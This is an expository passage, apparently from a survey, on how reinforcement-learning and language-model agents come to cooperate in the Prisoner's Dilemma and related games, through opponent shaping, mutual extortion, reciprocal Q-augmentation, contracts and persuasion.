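In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, *b* is 3/4 and *c* is 1/4, so αβ must be at least 1/3. An agent that expects 90% cooperation needs to believe its partner has at least a 37% chance of noticing. A worst-case agent has a β of zero, so it defects no matter how visible its intentions are.

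People in experiments often play anonymously over computers, where other players can't detect their intentions. Capraro and Halpern argue that people bring their beliefs from everyday life, where a guilty face can give them away. They cite evidence that people give more in public-goods games after seeing pictures of watching eyes. Their model also predicts several known patterns, such as more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when its benefit is larger. But this support is indirect, since the model assumes the two beliefs and derives behaviour from them. The beliefs may also be false, and an agent that wrongly thinks others can see its intentions would earn more by defecting.

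### Why independent learners miss these equilibria

Two agents that learn independently in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually start by acting more or less at random. Defecting earns 1/4 more per round, and it barely reduces later payoffs because neither agent's moves depend much on what the other did before. Both learn to defect before either has learned to reciprocate. After that, reciprocating is useless because the partner never cooperates.

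In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found that this happens with high probability even when agents calculate their policy gradients exactly. They attribute this to each agent treating the other as a fixed part of its surroundings.

Independent learning can sometimes lead to cooperation. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning can reach a cooperative strategy called Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The proof applies to self-play, where an agent's partner is a copy of itself.

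### Shaping what the partner learns

The method of Foerster and colleagues, called LOLA, was the first form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns. If the two policies are $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the agents' average total rewards, the first agent tries to increase

$$V_1(\theta_1,\; \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2), \qquad \Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

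Here $\Delta\theta_2$ is the change the partner would make in one ordinary learning step of size η. The agent can influence this step because the partner's reward depends on $\theta_1$. If the agent answers cooperation with cooperation, the partner earns more by cooperating and learns to do so more often. An ordinary learner doesn't count this later benefit when it updates its policy.

In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, while ordinary learners ended up defecting. LOLA also had the highest average payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against other learning algorithms. An agent that tried to exploit LOLA by looking one step further ahead gained nothing extra.

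However, a LOLA agent has to know its partner's policy or estimate it from the partner's behaviour. *COLA* (2022) points out that each LOLA agent also assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that a later method, M-FOS, shapes its partner without explicitly modelling it.

### How mutual extortion can end in cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for why agents that try to manipulate each other end up cooperating. The explanation starts with extortion, a strategy that rewards cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile.

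Suppose an extorter in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates half the time after its partner has cooperated and never after its partner has defected. A patient partner does best by always cooperating, which earns it 0.375 per round instead of the 0.25 it would get by always defecting. The extorter gets 0.875. Two such extorters with fixed strategies would soon both be defecting. But if both are learning, each finds that the other rewards it for cooperating more.

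Earlier methods of this kind needed a slow learner to extort a fast, ordinary one. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) combines both roles in one agent. The agent's neural network uses the history of the current game to adapt to its partner during play, which is known as in-context learning. Training changes the network much more slowly, over many games.

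Each game has 100 rounds. In each round, both agents get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a partner with a fixed strategy. Five random numbers set the chance that this partner cooperates in the first round and after each of the four results of the previous round. The agent has to work out from the game what kind of partner it has.

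The fixed partners vary, but few of them reward cooperation. With these payoffs, a patient agent gains by cooperating only if this raises its partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than 50 percentage points. If the partner reacts only to the agent's last move, with one randomly chosen probability of cooperating after the agent cooperates and another after it defects, the chance of meeting this condition is one in eight.

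Weis and colleagues trained agents with either A2C, a standard policy gradient method, or Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), a new method in which the network learns to predict whole games. Before each move, a PPI agent simulates the next 15 rounds for each action and becomes more likely to choose the action with the better result. Agents trained with either method learned to cooperate with each other.

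The researchers then tested the explanation one step at a time:

1. **Adapting.** They trained an agent only with fixed partners. It learned to recognise a partner's habits during a game and switch to the best reply.
2. **Extorting.** They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. With PPI, the extorter averaged about 0.9 per round, and with A2C about 1.25, which is more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation.
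3. **Cooperating.** They let two extorters train against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and training then reinforced this change.

The agents ended up defecting instead of cooperating when the researchers removed either of two parts of the training. In one test, the researchers told the agent at the start of each game what its partner's habits were, or that its partner was another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed partners. In both cases, the agents no longer needed to learn about their partner during the game, so they didn't develop the adaptability that makes extortion possible.

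The last step was less reliable with A2C, and some pairs of extorters went back to defecting after a period of cooperation. The experiments used only the Prisoner's Dilemma and small networks, although Weis and colleagues expect the mechanism to carry over to large models that already learn in context.

These agents don't become generous. Partway through training, they still begin their games by trying to extort their partner. A cautious agent that cooperates whenever it has enough risk capital could be easy to extort.

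### Estimating the partner's payoff from one's own

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, take a different approach. Their agent sees only its own rewards but imagines being in its partner's position. It learns to predict its partner's response $\hat a_j$ to each action $a_i$ it could take, and then values its actions by

$$Q^C(s, a_i, a_j) = Q(s, a_i, a_j) + \lambda\, Q(s, \hat a_j, a_i)$$

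The first term is the agent's own long-run reward in situation *s*. The second estimates its partner's reward as what the agent would get if it and its partner swapped actions, and λ is the weight the agent gives this estimate. The estimate makes sense only if both agents face a similar game, but their payoffs don't have to be equal. In tests with unequal payoffs, the agents still learned to cooperate.

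The players don't share payoffs, but the designers built concern for the partner into the agent, as in the prosocial agents described earlier. This makes the agent easy to exploit. In a Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and mutual defection gave each 1, it averaged 0.7 against a selfish PPO learner, which got 3.7.

Morri and colleagues therefore added a second, hostile policy that subtracts the partner's estimated reward instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse off its partner's actions leave it than a cooperative partner's would. When the total passes a limit, the agent uses the hostile policy for a fixed number of rounds, then resets the total and cooperates again.

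The table shows the combined payoff per round when a PPO learner plays a copy of itself or this switching agent. The switching agent either uses policies trained beforehand or learns them while playing.

| Game | Two PPO learners | PPO with a pretrained switching agent | PPO with a learning switching agent | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
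| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

The PPO learner is still selfish in these tests. It cooperates because the switching agent makes defecting unprofitable.

Retaliation was less useful in a small version of Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. Two PPO learners scored 14 together, a PPO learner and a switching agent scored 16, and a PPO learner and an agent that never retaliated scored 18. These scores varied a lot between runs. The switching agent often attacked its partner, which left less time for cleaning and picking.

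The method currently works only for two agents, where it is clear whom to punish. Morri and colleagues state that the agent doesn't need access to its partner's policy, but one of their training formulas averages over that policy.

### Training language models to reciprocate

Many language models are fairly cooperative before any training on games. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning removes this tendency. They trained models from several families on three games, rewarding each agent for its own score, and the agents became greedy in every game. In one game, players tell each other how much they value some coins and then propose a split. The agents were honest about how much they valued the coins but claimed all of them.

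LOLA would take too much computation for models of this size. Piche and colleagues instead used a simpler form of opponent shaping from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average. Ordinary training reinforces an action in round *t* in proportion to the agent's own advantage $A^1_t$. The new method uses

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

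where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well the agent has done recently. If it has done well, training reinforces actions that help its partner, and if it has done badly, training discourages them.

With this method, the models learned tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game about dividing items without talking, they achieved about 86% of the gains from full cooperation and often stopped cooperating for good after a single defection. They lost little to partners that always defected. A greedy agent trained against one of these models, held fixed, learned to cooperate. But similarly trained greedy agents learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model without this training.

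Piche and colleagues also trained models on the sum of both agents' rewards. These models cooperated perfectly with each other, but greedy agents took everything from them. Training on this fully shared reward had taught them to cooperate, but not to stop cooperating with a partner who didn't.

The results have two limits. Only six of eight training runs produced highly cooperative agents in the coin game, and the researchers used those six for the test against greedy learners. Training, though not running the finished model, also requires access to the partner's rewards, so companies that train competing agents would have to share this information.

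### Contracts that hold agents to their word

Agents that can't find reciprocity on their own may still cooperate if someone enforces their agreements. Hughes and colleagues tested this in a three-player game where each player starts with five chips. On each turn, a player gives one of its chips to another player or throws it away. Whoever ends up with the most chips wins a prize of 1, which tied players split.

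If nobody gives anything away, each player gets 1/3. Two players that exchange chips get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing, but each would rather receive a chip and give none back. Ordinary learners soon stopped giving. When one of them was replaced with a program that returned the first player's gifts, the first player learned to give. So the learners could respond to reciprocity, but they didn't develop it on their own.

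In the next version, players could offer contracts that named a partner and an action for each of the two. If two offers matched, the game forced both players to do what they had agreed. Two players with access to contracts learned to exchange chips and beat a third player without access.

The researchers then replaced force with a fine of 1 for any player that didn't keep its promise within six turns. The fine equals the whole prize, so a player never gains by breaking a contract. But untrained agents break contracts by accident, and they would learn to avoid fines by never signing. To prevent this, the researchers sometimes made agents propose matching contracts during training. The agents first agreed not to give each other chips and only later discovered the benefit of exchanging them.

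In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a worst-case agent will sign a contract that forces both sides to cooperate, because signing guarantees it a payoff of 3/4. Without a contract, it can secure only 1/4. If its partner can break the contract and pay a fine to a third party, signing guarantees the agent less than 1/4. It will then sign only if it receives enough of the fine itself, which means at least 1/4 if it keeps its own promise.

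### Spreading cooperation by persuasion

Contracts need an authority that all agents must obey. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead tests adding an agent that argues for cooperation. Two teams of five language models play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each team's members take turns arguing for a choice and then vote. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points, and if both defect, each loses 3. If only one team defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. In three of the rounds, these points are multiplied by three, five and ten respectively.

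The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-14B on cooperative arguments from a stronger model, Kimi-K2. A team of five untrained copies cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. Replacing one of them with the trained agent raised this to 62.2%, and a team of five trained agents reached 95.6%.

Most of the increase seems to have come from the trained agent's arguments. When that agent could only announce its vote, the team cooperated 38% of the time. But adding an agent trained on general reasoning problems also raised cooperation, to 41%, so part of the effect may not come from cooperative training. The effect also depended on the game's story. In a separate test with five runs per story, one trained agent raised cooperation from 38% to 80% when the game was about sharing computer chips, but only from 32% to 36% when it was about a trade war.

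Some of the cooperation lasted after an untrained agent replaced the trained one. In teams that had reached a stable high level of cooperation, it fell from 92.6% to 64.3%. In a team of Llama models, an agent trained to argue for defection instead lowered cooperation from 62% to 13%.

One agent may be enough only when it can address everyone at once. In a simulation where 100 agents met in pairs to trade, half had to be trained before the untrained agents traded more successfully with each other, and their success rate then rose only from 34.8% to 38.2%.

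The trained agent also differs from a tit-for-tat player. The researchers selected examples in which the model cooperated whatever the other team had done, and excluded arguments for retaliation. A team that followed the model's advice to cooperate against an opponent that always defected would lose 150 points over the game, compared with 75 if it defected too.

### Who supplies the cooperation?

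These mechanisms differ in how much of the cooperation comes from the agents' own choices:

| Origin | Mechanism | What others supply |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the agents | Retaliation in a repeated game | Repeated meetings with no known end |
| Found by the agents | Fear that others will notice a defection | Experience of everyday life |
| Found by the agents | Opponent shaping | A learning rule that considers the partner's learning |
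| Found by the agents | In-context learning and mutual extortion | A varied set of training partners |
| Seeded by a designer | Reciprocal Q-Augmentation | Concern for the partner and a rule for retaliating |
| Seeded by a designer | Persuasion | An agent trained to argue for cooperation |
| Enforced from outside | Contracts | An authority that controls actions or imposes fines |

Cooperation can be partly built in and partly learned. Foerster and colleagues count reciprocity as emergent only if it results from learning, so they exclude algorithms such as M-Qubed, whose designers wrote rules for it. By this standard, cooperation is built into the switching agent of Morri and colleagues, but not into the selfish learner that plays with it. The learner's payoffs never change, and it discovers by trial and error that cooperating with this partner brings a higher payoff than defecting.
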